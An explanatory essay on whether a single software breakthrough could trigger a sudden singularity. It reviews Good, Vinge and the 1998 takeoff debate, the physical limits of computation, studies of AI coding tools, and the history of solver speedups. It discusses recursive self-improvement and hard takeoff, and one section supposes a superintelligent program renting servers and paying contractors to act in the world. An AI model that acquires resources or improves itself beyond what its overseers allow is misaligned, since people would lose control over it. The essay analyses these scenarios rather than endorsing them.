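# Could a single software breakthrough trigger a sudden singularity?

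## What exactly is claimed, and where does the claim come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical change after which technical progress becomes far faster and far harder to predict than before. Most writers tie it to the creation of an intelligence greater than human intelligence. Some expect the change to take decades. Others think it could come abruptly, and a few think a single software breakthrough could trigger it. In their view, one idea in artificial intelligence (AI), protein engineering or positioning individual atoms could be enough, and everything else would follow soon after.

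The case for a sudden singularity depends on a difference in how hardware and software improve. Hardware is the chips, the memory and the machines that hold them. Software is the information that the hardware works on, including ordinary programs and the learned numbers inside a neural network, which is a program built from many small trainable elements. Improving hardware takes factories and materials, while improving software takes, at least in principle, only a better set of symbols, which anyone who has it can copy in seconds.

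### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

The word "singularity" is older than the theory that a software breakthrough could trigger one. In 1958, the mathematician Stan Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, a founder of computing, spoke of accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technological progress.

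The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

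Writers now use the term recursive self-improvement for this loop, in which AI systems improve the systems that do the improving. Good's reasoning shows that the loop can start, but it doesn't establish how long each round takes or how much better each new machine is. If every round is harder than the one before, the same loop produces slow improvement. Good also wrote of "machines" in general, so his argument covers better chips as much as better programs.

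Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the idea famous with a forecast in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In a note added in 2003, he still found that range reasonable. The 1993 paper lists four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that the first three depend on better hardware.

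Of the two passages in Vinge's essay that matter most here, one suggests a sudden software singularity and the other a gradual approach to it. Vinge expected the precipitating event to surprise even the researchers involved, and he imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He could describe what might come "a month or two (or a day or two)" later only by analogy with the rise of humankind. But he also thought that writing the software would be tricky, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He expected symptoms along the way, such as automation reaching higher and higher-level jobs, so the event could still surprise researchers after years of visible signs.

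AI's passage from roughly human level to vastly superhuman is usually called a hard takeoff if it takes hours to months, and a soft takeoff if it takes years or decades. Vinge used both terms in 1998, alongside a third possibility in which the singularity never happens or nobody recognises it.

Vinge's definition doesn't include speed, though. When critics pressed him that year, he summarized his position in two points: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that progress afterwards would be qualitatively less understandable than past advances. Neither point mentions software or a single breakthrough. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) later included speed, defining the singularity as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. But "fairly rapidly" could mean many different speeds,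 so anyone who expects a sudden singularity has to argue for the suddenness separately.

### The argument in four premises

No canonical text sets that argument out in full. Its parts turn up in essays and mailing-list posts, and they fit together like this:

1. Information has no fixed speed limit on change.
2. Software, being information, therefore improves faster than hardware.
3. One insight can be enough.
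4. The gain from that insight then feeds on itself, or at least spreads quickly.

The argument about speed goes back at least to Vinge's essay. Vinge wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such trials faster still would, he argued, open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. John Clark, a contributor to a 1998 email discussion, made a similar point about minds that can edit themselves. He said they would evolve so fast because their evolution would be Lamarckian, meaning that a change acquired in use passes on directly without waiting for genes. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this suggests an AI would change *faster*, all else equal (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He thought the whole dispute was about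 how much faster, and whether all else is equal.

A Lifeboat Foundation blog post, written when most computers had two processor cores, argues against waiting for hardware. It claims that the benefits of a singularity depend on better software, because existing programs had no continuous learning built in and left much of the parallel hardware idle. Dan Clemmensen, a self-described "radical singulatarian", expected a leap for a different reason. Clemmensen (1998) called the productivity of software and hardware development "horrible", said that people were still taking baby steps, and concluded that a breakthrough was "not unreasonable". Low productivity leaves room for a large gain, but it is weak evidence that one idea will deliver it.

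The closest thing to a full statement of the claim is the essay *Paths to the Singularity*. It describes an entity modestly more intelligent than the cleverest human, whose mind is software running on computers across the internet. The essay defines intelligence as "technical creativity". Because the entity is both made of technology and good at technology, it can rewrite its own software and raise its abilities in a rapid feedback loop. But the scenario starts with the entity already in existence. To explain how it might be created, the essay lists research approaches, including fuzzy logic, neural networks and genetic algorithms, and says any mix of them might work.

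So the founding texts are much more about the feedback loop than about a lone insight. Good doesn't discuss such an insight, and Vinge's surprised researchers had only changed some settings.

However, the conclusion depends on both of these claims. If one insight is not enough, a single breakthrough can't trigger the singularity. If the gain neither feeds on itself nor spreads, the breakthrough yields a very good product but no singularity. The conclusion depends much less on the claims about information and hardware. Information doesn't need to change at unlimited speed, only fast enough that nothing slows the loop before it produces a singularity. Software could also make the decisive leap soon even if it had lagged behind hardware for fifty years. Conversely, a record of software outpacing hardware through thousands of small gains would give little reason to expect one large gain.

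The claim also depends on a condition that is missing from the four premises. A new program can change the world in a week only if machines able to run it already exist. Writers call this a compute overhang, meaning that existing hardware could run far more capable software than anyone has yet written. Vinge's remark about tricky software implies an overhang, because if the programs come late, powerful machines will already exist. Nobody knew how late they would be. Vinge reported that researchers at a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence disagreed widely about the brain's raw computing power. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Others conjectured that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case those computers could fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

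Clark and Vinge differed on which fields could produce a singularity. Clark wrote in the 1998 discussion that AI is only one path, that nanotechnology (building with atomic precision) is another, and that "you only need one path to go somewhere." Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. In his replies to his critics, he agreed that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not produce one, because the design problems would grow so complex that progress would level off. By his standard, an insight in protein engineering or atom placement would count only if it led to greater intelligence.

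### Two meanings of "trigger"

A software breakthrough could trigger a singularity by being a single large jump in ability, so that the best program is a useful assistant one day and outdoes every human researcher the next. Or it could be a modest step that makes a program just good enough at AI research that each improvement it makes helps it make the next. Little would look different in the first week, but progress would keep speeding up.

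People often confuse the claim that AI performance could jump suddenly with the claim that progress would compound, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. A history of sudden leaps in performance would make a large jump more believable without showing that anything compounds afterwards. A measured acceleration in AI progress would point to compounding, but not to a large jump, because it could come entirely from small improvements.

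Clark (1998) raised that last possibility by asking what happens if AI needs a billion small insights but the rate of discovering them increases astronomically. In that scenario there is no single breakthrough, unless we count whichever small insight happened to carry the system over the threshold. Hanson answered that he would first need to hear why the rate should rise so much.

Whether the claim holds depends almost entirely on one question, which differs between the two meanings. For a giant jump, the question is how much one idea can do, and fast copying might do the rest. For a spark, the idea can be small, and the question is whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

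### The 1998 discussion

Both versions drew organised criticism in 1998. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that people discussing the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one idea. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join a debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change.

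Eliezer Yudkowsky took the strongest software-only position. He was drafting a design for what he called a seed AI, a program built to improve itself. In his written comment, he said the decisive moment would come when a cycle of smarter minds building still smarter ones takes off "on a software level" and does not stop. He wrote that the whole process might last a fraction of a second and that the seed could be far less capable than a human. In the email debate, he estimated that with computing power equal to one human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have an intelligence with superhuman scientific abilities running within five years. The singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. With much less computing power, he allowed ten years. He thought the world's existing resources would suffice, "given no technical improvement whatsoever in any field outside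 my own". He never received support on the scale of the Manhattan Project, so the forecast was never tested.

Yudkowsky based his confidence on AI's history, which he described as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures", and he named five wins. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, argued that if most progress came from half a dozen big insights, someone could write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anybody else. This was plainly false, so Hanson inferred that lots of little insights, which take years of reading and experience to accumulate, must matter a great deal. He added that Douglas Lenat, who produced one of the five wins, had drawn the opposite lesson from his own success. Lenat's program EURISKO used rules of thumb to improve its own rules of thumb. Afterwards he decided that researchers had already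 found most of the big wins, and he turned to Cyc, a project to collect huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge.

Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day by more or less writing the page. He gave each of his five wins a sentence:

- HEARSAY II: use many small procedures that share global data instead of a hierarchy of procedures.
- David Marr's theory of vision: extract simple features from pixels, then complex features from simple ones.
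- Neural networks: catch a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly.
- Copycat: build analogies out of smaller features at several levels.
- EURISKO: let heuristics that apply to any field apply to heuristics too.

As for the years of study, he pointed to general relativity, whose core idea fits into two sentences that take years to understand. He argued that it was one big, very complex insight rather than many small ones. He also said that Lenat was simply wrong and that Cyc had failed all its major goals.

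The relativity example is a good one, but it also supports Hanson. Yudkowsky granted that the science a big insight fits into consists largely of small insights, so a two-sentence idea is powerful only for people or programs that already know the rest of the science. He also cited a biological model by a researcher named Orr, which supports both men's positions because adaptation in it needs a few major mutations and a rapidly growing number of minor ones.

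They also disagreed about past breakthroughs and whether these were relevant to AI. Hanson accepted that there may have been breakthroughs in the human past, but he saw them as sharp changes in growth *rates*, not in levels. The number of Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. He wrote that history might therefore be a reason to expect faster growth, which is far from "AI gods in a few weeks". Yudkowsky thought the comparison irrelevant because, he argued, evolution had raised human intelligence, and intelligence had raised culture and population, but intelligence had never raised itself. For a self-improving AI he wrote the equation y′ = P(y), in which the rate of progress y′ depends on the level y already reached. An equation of this form can describe a curve that flattens out or one that explodes, depending on P, which nobody knew. Yudkowsky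 conceded that he would bet all his worldly possessions against a real AI following the equation. His projections came from working through a design that did not yet exist, and he labelled the last of them as guesses.

In a later message, Yudkowsky said explicitly that each model of AI would either reach its full potential in a run of at most a few hours or bog down in a run that would take centuries.

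Other participants doubted that there would be any single point of change. Alexander Chislenko no longer expected one event after which development would speed up without limit, though he foresaw periods of very fast growth in many areas. He argued that if today's machines can model a small insect, a million times more memory and speed will produce many very fast insects, and anything better will require better design methods. Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he questioned whether it would quickly surpass that level, since human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and had not used it to make themselves smarter. He added that even after a leap in intelligence, slow institutions and physical processes would hold back the effects. Damien Sullivan noted that a self-improvement loop was already running, since engineers use each chip to design the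 next. He could see why such a loop would be exponential but not why it would be explosive.

By 17 September Hanson (1998) observed that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend sudden, very rapid economic growth. Yudkowsky objected to the implication that he was fighting a lone cause. The key word was "here", he wrote, and he named the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler as allies elsewhere. There was a candidate closer to hand. The day before, the list had carried a post in which Vinge said how he would bet, while calling it foolish to bet at all. Here is his ranking, from most to least probable, as Finney and colleagues preserve it:

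1. A very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", meaning that it arises in systems spread over many small connected processors.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Tied: intelligence amplification, in which computers extend human minds, and "Metaman", in which people and machines together become a superhuman whole, probably by a very gentle takeoff.

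Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed but would neither elaborate on nor defend them. The ranking reflects one well-informed man's hunches and deserves about that much weight.

Vinge, the writer most closely associated with the singularity, thought a very hard takeoff the most likely outcome and a failure of software the next most likely. He even gave the failure a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a play on the observation that computing power grows exponentially. Under this law, the maximum effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Every tenfold gain in hardware adds the same fixed amount, so a millionfold gain adds only six times that amount. Vinge meant the law as the explanation that analysts might give in 2050 if every attempt at very large systems had ended in collapse. He did not claim that it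 was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of "effectiveness".

He did suggest how to tell which outcome was more likely. He would bet on the Counterpoint if building large systems remained deterministic engineering, with people specifying what each part does. If developers instead began to get results from very powerful hardware by non-deterministic, biological methods, so that the most powerful systems were best described in the terms we use for animals, he would bet on the singularity. Today's neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing line by line, seem much closer to the second case.

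## In what sense can information change arbitrarily fast?

A neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in a file that anyone with access can alter, copy or send to another continent. This makes it seem as if information could change arbitrarily fast.

Saying that information can change arbitrarily fast conflates three speeds. Changing information means replacing some symbols with others. Improving it means finding symbols that do a job better. Changing the world with it means that people, machines and markets behave differently as a result. A sudden singularity requires all three to be fast, but only the first is indisputably fast.

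### Copying, editing and sending

A computer edits a file by writing new values over old ones. It copies a file by reading the values and writing them somewhere else, and sends a file by copying it to another computer.

Suppose a large AI model fills one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link carries ten billion bits a second, so it can transfer the model in about 13 minutes. Each machine that receives the model can pass it on. If every copy produces one more copy every 13 minutes, a thousand machines have the model after a little over two hours, and a million have it after about four and a half. They can use it only if they are powerful enough to run it, so fast copying matters most where there is already a compute overhang.

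The limit in this example is bandwidth, the number of bits a connection carries per second. The speed of light hardly matters, because a signal travelling at that speed covers the 20,000 kilometres to the opposite side of the Earth in about a fifteenth of a second. The delay is a problem only when distant computers have to exchange results many times a second, and then a better cable can't remove it.

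### What physics allows

Physics sets limits, so "arbitrarily" isn't literally true. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* lists three. Energy limits how many operations a system can perform per second. Entropy, which in effect counts the system's possible physical states, limits how many bits it can hold. The speed of light limits how fast those bits can travel.

Margolus and Levitin derived the limit on operations in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*. They calculated how soon a quantum system can reach a state completely distinguishable from its present one. An earlier bound on this time depended on the spread of the system's energy, which can be arbitrarily large even when the average energy is fixed, so it still allowed arbitrarily fast change. Margolus and Levitin ruled this out with a bound that depends only on the average energy.

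Their proof is short. A quantum state is a sum of components, each with its own energy Eₙ and its own share |cₙ|² of the whole. The overlap between the state now and the state after a time t is

S(t) = Σ |cₙ|² e^(−iEₙt/ħ),

where ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π. The new state is completely distinguishable from the old one when S(t) = 0. For every x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), and applying this inequality to the sum gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, where E is the average energy above the system's lowest level. So the change takes at least h/4E.

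A system can alternate between two states at that rate, but it can pass through a long sequence of different states only half as fast, at no more than 2E/h states per second. Margolus and Levitin calculate that one extra joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, can add at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second to a computer's speed. That is enough to flip every bit of the one-terabyte model more than 300 million trillion times a second.

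In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied the flipping rate to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that turns all its mass into useful energy, and found that it could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Parallel processing wouldn't raise this total, because spreading the energy over more logic gates slows each gate. Ordinary laptops are far slower because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles and they use billions of electrons to register a single bit. Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach the limit.

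Erasing information also releases heat, and the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that the minimum is k_BT ln 2 for each lost bit, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so overwriting the whole one-terabyte model must release at least about 23 billionths of a joule. An operation that loses no information can in principle run without giving off heat, although Lloyd recounts that von Neumann had guessed every logical operation must release some. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can consist entirely of operations that lose no information.

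These limits barely weaken the argument for a sudden singularity, which doesn't require unlimited speed. The limits that matter in practice are much tighter and come from hardware (chips, memory and cables).

### Why improving takes longer than changing

Changing a file is easy because any new symbols will do, but few of the possible changes improve it. An edit of n bits has 2ⁿ candidates, so ten bits give 1,024, and 30 characters, at eight bits each, give about 1.8 × 10⁷². If Lloyd's ultimate laptop had been running since the Big Bang and had tested one candidate with every operation, it would have tried about one in 7,500 of them.

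In practice, people use feedback to guide the search for better software. A programmer uses an error message to decide where to look for a fault. Training a neural network is also a guided search. The computer measures the network's error on a batch of examples, calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce that error, adjusts all the weights together and repeats. So 2ⁿ shows how much a search needs guidance, but it isn't an estimate of how long an improvement takes.

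A good insight provides this kind of guidance, since it rules out most candidates before anyone tests them. The best argument for the software premise is that a short idea might turn a hopeless search into a quick one, and the idea would then spread in seconds.

But even a guided search can take a long time. Suppose that training the one-terabyte model takes 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that a cluster of chips completes 2.7 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. Training then lasts about 7.4 million seconds, or 86 days, which is more than 9,000 times as long as sending the finished model over the 10-gigabit link. It takes this long because of the chips that people can build and buy, not because of fundamental physics. Even if each arithmetic operation needed ten thousand logical ones, the Margolus-Levitin limit would allow a system with one joule of energy to complete the whole run in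 less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

If an insight made training ten times more efficient, the run would reach the same result in less than nine days, and with a thousandfold gain it would take about two hours.

Someone still has to find out whether the new method works, though. Developers can change the ordinary program around a model and see the effect within seconds, and researchers can try a new training method on a small model first. But a method that helps a small model may do little for a large one, so researchers eventually need a full run. At 86 days per run, testing ten ideas takes 860 days if each depends on the result of the one before. If the ideas are independent, all ten runs can finish in 86 days, but only with ten times the hardware.

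The arithmetic also shows how little computation the fastest forecasts allow, such as Yudkowsky's idea of an ascent that lasts a fraction of a second. In half a second, the cluster in this example completes about one fifteen-millionth of its training run. An ascent that short is possible only if the program can find and check all its improvements with that much computation. Small edits to ordinary code might need so little, but anything that requires retraining the model would need far more, unless the new method is millions of times more efficient.

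### More's argument about the outside world

Even if a vastly superhuman program did appear overnight, Max More argued in the 1998 discussion, slow institutions and physical processes would hold back its effects. A mind that thinks at enormous speed still has to run experiments and wait for the results. It also needs money and the cooperation of people and companies that act much more slowly. More therefore predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which progress would accelerate but a superintelligence would join the existing economy and work mostly at the pace of the organisations that dominate it.

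More argued that the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. He thought a single one would hardly accelerate the economy. As a precedent, he wrote that firms had used computers for decades but had become more productive only in the previous few years, after redesigning their processes around the machines. He granted that purely intellectual advances might face fewer constraints, and that physical change would be faster in a world that already had advanced robots and full nanotechnology.

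A 100-day project, half spent thinking and half spent waiting for experiments, illustrates his argument. If the thinking became a million times faster, the project would still take 50 days, so the work would be only twice as fast.

One reply is that a much faster thinker wouldn't wait the same 50 days for experiments. It could use its extra thought to choose better experiments and simulate others, like the "what if" trials Vinge described. If it needed only one experiment in ten, the 100-day project would take five days. It wouldn't have to build its own factories either. The entity in *Paths to the Singularity* already runs on computers across the internet, and from there it could rent servers, pay contractors and send designs to laboratories and manufacturers. Another participant in the 1998 discussion thought that superintelligence without nanotechnology could transform important features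 of the world very quickly, even if it couldn't turn the Earth into a giant computer within days.

The reply is right that waiting time can shrink. But a simulation is only as good as the knowledge that goes into it, and where that knowledge runs out, someone has to take a measurement. So the two sides disagree about how many trials are unavoidable, which varies by field. Even a very clever researcher has to wait for living cells to grow, while a software test can take seconds. More's argument is therefore strongest where the work involves matter and weakest where both the work and the product are information.

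### What cheap code has done so far

Software development is therefore a useful test of More's argument, because nobody has to manufacture or transport anything and AI has already made one stage, writing code, much faster. If even this speedup shrinks before it reaches users, speedups in fields that depend on physical experiments will probably shrink at least as much.

Raw counts of new software can be misleading. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) reports that Python packages (bundles of code that programmers share) created after the launch of ChatGPT averaged 13 releases in their first year, compared with six for packages created in 2014. The average had already reached ten for packages created in 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed, so software that automates testing and publishing may explain the rise just as well as AI does.

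*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) makes a more careful comparison. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant website for hosting code, and combines GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on AI tool use. Some developers had adopted autocomplete, which suggests code as they type. Others had adopted agents that write and edit code under their supervision, or autonomous agents that take a whole task and return finished changes.

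The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool but had been similarly active one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately. They then measured how much each adopter's weekly output rose from its level in the 11 weeks before adoption, relative to the matched developer. The figures below cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting had faded. A commit is a recorded set of changes, a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the main project, and a release is a numbered version for people to use.

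| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not reported |

Together, the three kinds of tool raised commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Lines of code rose about seventeenfold, but AI tends to write wordy code, so that figure overstates the gain in output.

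Developers might adopt a tool just when they are about to get busy, which would exaggerate its apparent effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise in commits of about 23%, far below the 109% for supervised agents. Another group used a different method and found a much smaller effect of AI on coding activity. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. The group estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

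The GitHub comparison supports the claim that better software spreads quickly. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain in commits slipped and then levelled off during 2025. It rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November. These developers already had the tool, so improved weights could change their work within weeks.

The gain shrank on its way to a release because people still had to review the code, fit it together and decide when it was ready. Demirer and colleagues model this as a chain of stages, each combining the output of the previous stage with human effort. If one stage produces A times as much as before and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

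[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

times as much. Here θ measures how heavily a stage relies on the one before it, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, where σ measures how easily extra input can replace human effort. When σ is below 1, extra code is worth little without extra review. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25.

With those values, an infinite supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by only 59%. After all five later stages, the gain in releases would be about 9.5%. The formula already gives a gain of 9.1% for the extra code that autocomplete actually produced, so writing code even faster would add almost nothing.

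That ceiling is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and it assumes that human effort at the later stages never changes. Supervised agents also produced more files, commits and pull requests than it predicted, probably because they help with those stages directly. The ceiling exists only while some stage still requires people. So the results support More about a tool that speeds up one part of a job, but they don't refute the reply about a mind that could do the whole job.

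Even a software release has no effect until somebody uses it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before coding agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026, and new apps on Google's Play Store recovered modestly after a long decline. But Demirer and colleagues found no increase in any of these stores in the total ratings or downloads that each month's new products attracted in their first three months. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

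The additional apps may be worse. Or they may be just as good but compete for a fixed amount of attention, so that even excellent software would take time to find users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Their figures leave out software that companies write for their own use, and downloads are a rough measure of value. They also had barely a year of data on apps launched since coding agents arrived, so usage may still catch up, as productivity eventually did with More's office computers. But even a delay of a year or two would count strongly against the prediction that a breakthrough will transform the world in weeks.

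## Has software improved faster than hardware?

The argument for a sudden singularity assumes that software improves faster than hardware because software is information. Researchers can check this against history because many old programs and computers still work. They can measure software's effect on speed by running an old and a new program on the same problem and machine, and hardware's effect by running the same program on an old and a new machine.

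The first comparison measures algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed result. Suppose a program has to find a name in an alphabetical list of 1,000. If it reads from the top, it may need 1,000 steps. If it looks in the middle, discards the half that can't contain the name and repeats, it needs at most ten. The second method is 100 times as efficient on the same computer. With a million names, the two methods need 1,000,000 steps and 20, so the second is 50,000 times as efficient. This is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its advantage grows with the amount of computation. Any estimate of how much software has improved therefore depends on the size of the problem.

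A popular example is factoring, which means splitting a number into the primes that multiply to give it. *Anticipating the singularity* (Wood, 2008) repeats a calculation by Geordie Rose of the quantum-computing company D-Wave, which Yudkowsky had reported. IBM's Blue Gene/L, a 2007 supercomputer, would take ten years to factor a 75-digit number with a 1977 algorithm. An Apple II, a 1977 home computer, would take three years with a 2007 algorithm. If the old algorithm would take T years on the old computer, the hardware gain is T/10 and the software gain is T/3, which is about 3.3 times as large. The comparison favours hardware, because it sets a supercomputer against a home computer. But Rose calculated these times instead of measuring them, and they apply to only one size of number.

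### Software that makes plans

The longest measured records come from linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of limits. One early problem, finding the cheapest diet that meets a person's nutritional needs, had 21 constraints and 77 variables and took 120 person-days to solve by hand (Bixby, 2012, *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*).

Bixby helped create two of the leading commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi. He found that better algorithms made CPLEX about 3,300 times faster at linear programming between 1988 and 2004, while computers became about 1,600 times faster. The combined speedup was about 5.3 million times, enough to cut two months of computing to about a second.

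Software improved faster than hardware over Bixby's 16 years, but more slowly over the next two decades. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had hardly improved since 2004, and slides from Gurobi (2017) still reported little progress. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared the best solvers from the two ends of that period. They estimated that hardware had become about 20 times faster and linear-programming algorithms only about nine times faster.

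Algorithms did better on mixed-integer problems, in which some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as how many factories to open. Koch and colleagues estimated that software made solving these problems about 50 times faster, against the same 20 for hardware. These are averages, and the results for individual problems varied widely. An old solver on an old PC took more than 32 hours to solve one mixed-integer problem, while a new solver on a new PC took 2.7 seconds, almost 44,000 times faster. Another problem became only 33 times faster to solve, and better hardware could account for most of that.

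The average also depends on how researchers treat problems that the old program can't finish. Koch and colleagues found 149 problems in a standard collection that none of the old solvers could solve within 24 hours. They point out that a researcher could get any speed-up factor by including more such problems and allowing more time. They left these problems out of the average and reported them separately, which is one reason they think their figures understate the progress in algorithms. But developers had tuned the newer solvers on some of the test problems, which makes the progress look larger.

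Two studies of the solver CPLEX show how much the measured speedup depends on the method. Bixby ran 12 versions, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 mixed-integer problems, using identical machines. He multiplied the speedups from each version to the next and got a total of more than 29,000 times. Andrea Lodi, whose result Koch and colleagues report, compared the first and last of these versions directly on 1,734 problems and found a speedup of 68 times.

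The likely reason is the time limit of 30,000 seconds. In a direct comparison, a run that would have lasted a century counts as 30,000 seconds, which makes the old program look faster than it was. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the limit, against 67% for the 2007 version. Bixby's chain largely avoids this distortion, but each link covers a different set of problems, including those that had only just become solvable, where gains tend to be largest. Multiplying the links together may therefore give a speedup that no actual problem shows. Computers became about 1,600 times faster over a similar period, which is much less than the software speedup by Bixby's method and much more than the speedup by direct comparison.

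Larger figures need the same caution. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speed-up for mixed-integer solvers between 1991 and 2015, excluding hardware gains. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that one widely used set of solver measurements came from the chief executive of Gurobi, who had an incentive to show a lot of progress. But it adds that the time limit probably made his estimate too low.

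Solvers improved through many separate additions, such as better ways to simplify a problem before solving it and better rules for choosing which possibilities to explore first. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) concludes that no single technique explains their gains. Koch and colleagues add that these techniques reinforce one another, because removing some variables can allow another step to remove more. Even the biggest step in Bixby's record, a more than tenfold gain in 1998, came from existing ideas. Researchers had published them over some thirty years, but commercial solvers had used almost none until the CPLEX team added as many as it could in one version.

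### A race between old and new

Rose only calculated what would happen if old and new computers swapped programs. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider carried out such a swap in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020). A SAT solver looks for a way to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The researchers ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

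| Computer | Solvers from 1996–2003 | Solvers from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1999 | 53 | 94 |
| From 2019 | 80 | 191 |

New software on the old computer beat old software on the new computer by 94 problems to 80. But when Fichte and colleagues counted every problem solved by at least one solver in a team, both teams reached 124. They concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, and warned that other problems or solvers might give a different result.

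The table also shows why it is hard to separate the gains from software and hardware. New solvers alone added 41 solved problems and a new computer alone added 27, but the two together added 138. Some of the extra gain is expected because speed-ups multiply. Modern solvers also seem to be designed for modern machines. MapleSat, which won a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where it solved the fewest of the three new solvers. How much a new program improves on older ones may therefore depend on the hardware its programmers had.

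One of the extra solvers in this experiment fits Chislenko's remark that better hardware alone would produce only very fast insects. The solver, written by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, uses plain backtracking, the standard method until the late 1990s, in which a program tries values, hits a contradiction and goes back. It solved six problems on the old computer and only four on the new one. Another of Knuth's solvers, which learns from each contradiction to avoid similar ones, solved 31 problems on the old computer and 98 on the new one. However, when the researchers added a program that simplifies each formula first, the backtracking solver went from four problems to 45, so a modest change in software was enough to make the extra hardware useful.

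All six solvers in the main race already learned from contradictions, so the race doesn't measure how much that idea was worth.

### Less selective samples

Planning and SAT are attractive subjects for this research partly because people worked hard on them and succeeded. Software for other problems may have improved much less.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers SAT solving, board games, factoring, physics simulation, planning problems and machine learning. Grace estimated that gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and roughly half of that came from hardware. Solvers in SAT competitions improved by only 5–15% a year.

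Grace also quotes a case with much larger gains. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped up simulations of certain physical systems about a thousandfold, while better theory and algorithms added another factor of ten million. But that example comes from a report apparently meant to win support for large simulations. Grace warns that the best-known cases are often the fastest-improving ones, so many of the figures are probably optimistic. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that nobody has updated the figures since 2013 and that machine learning has progressed faster since then.

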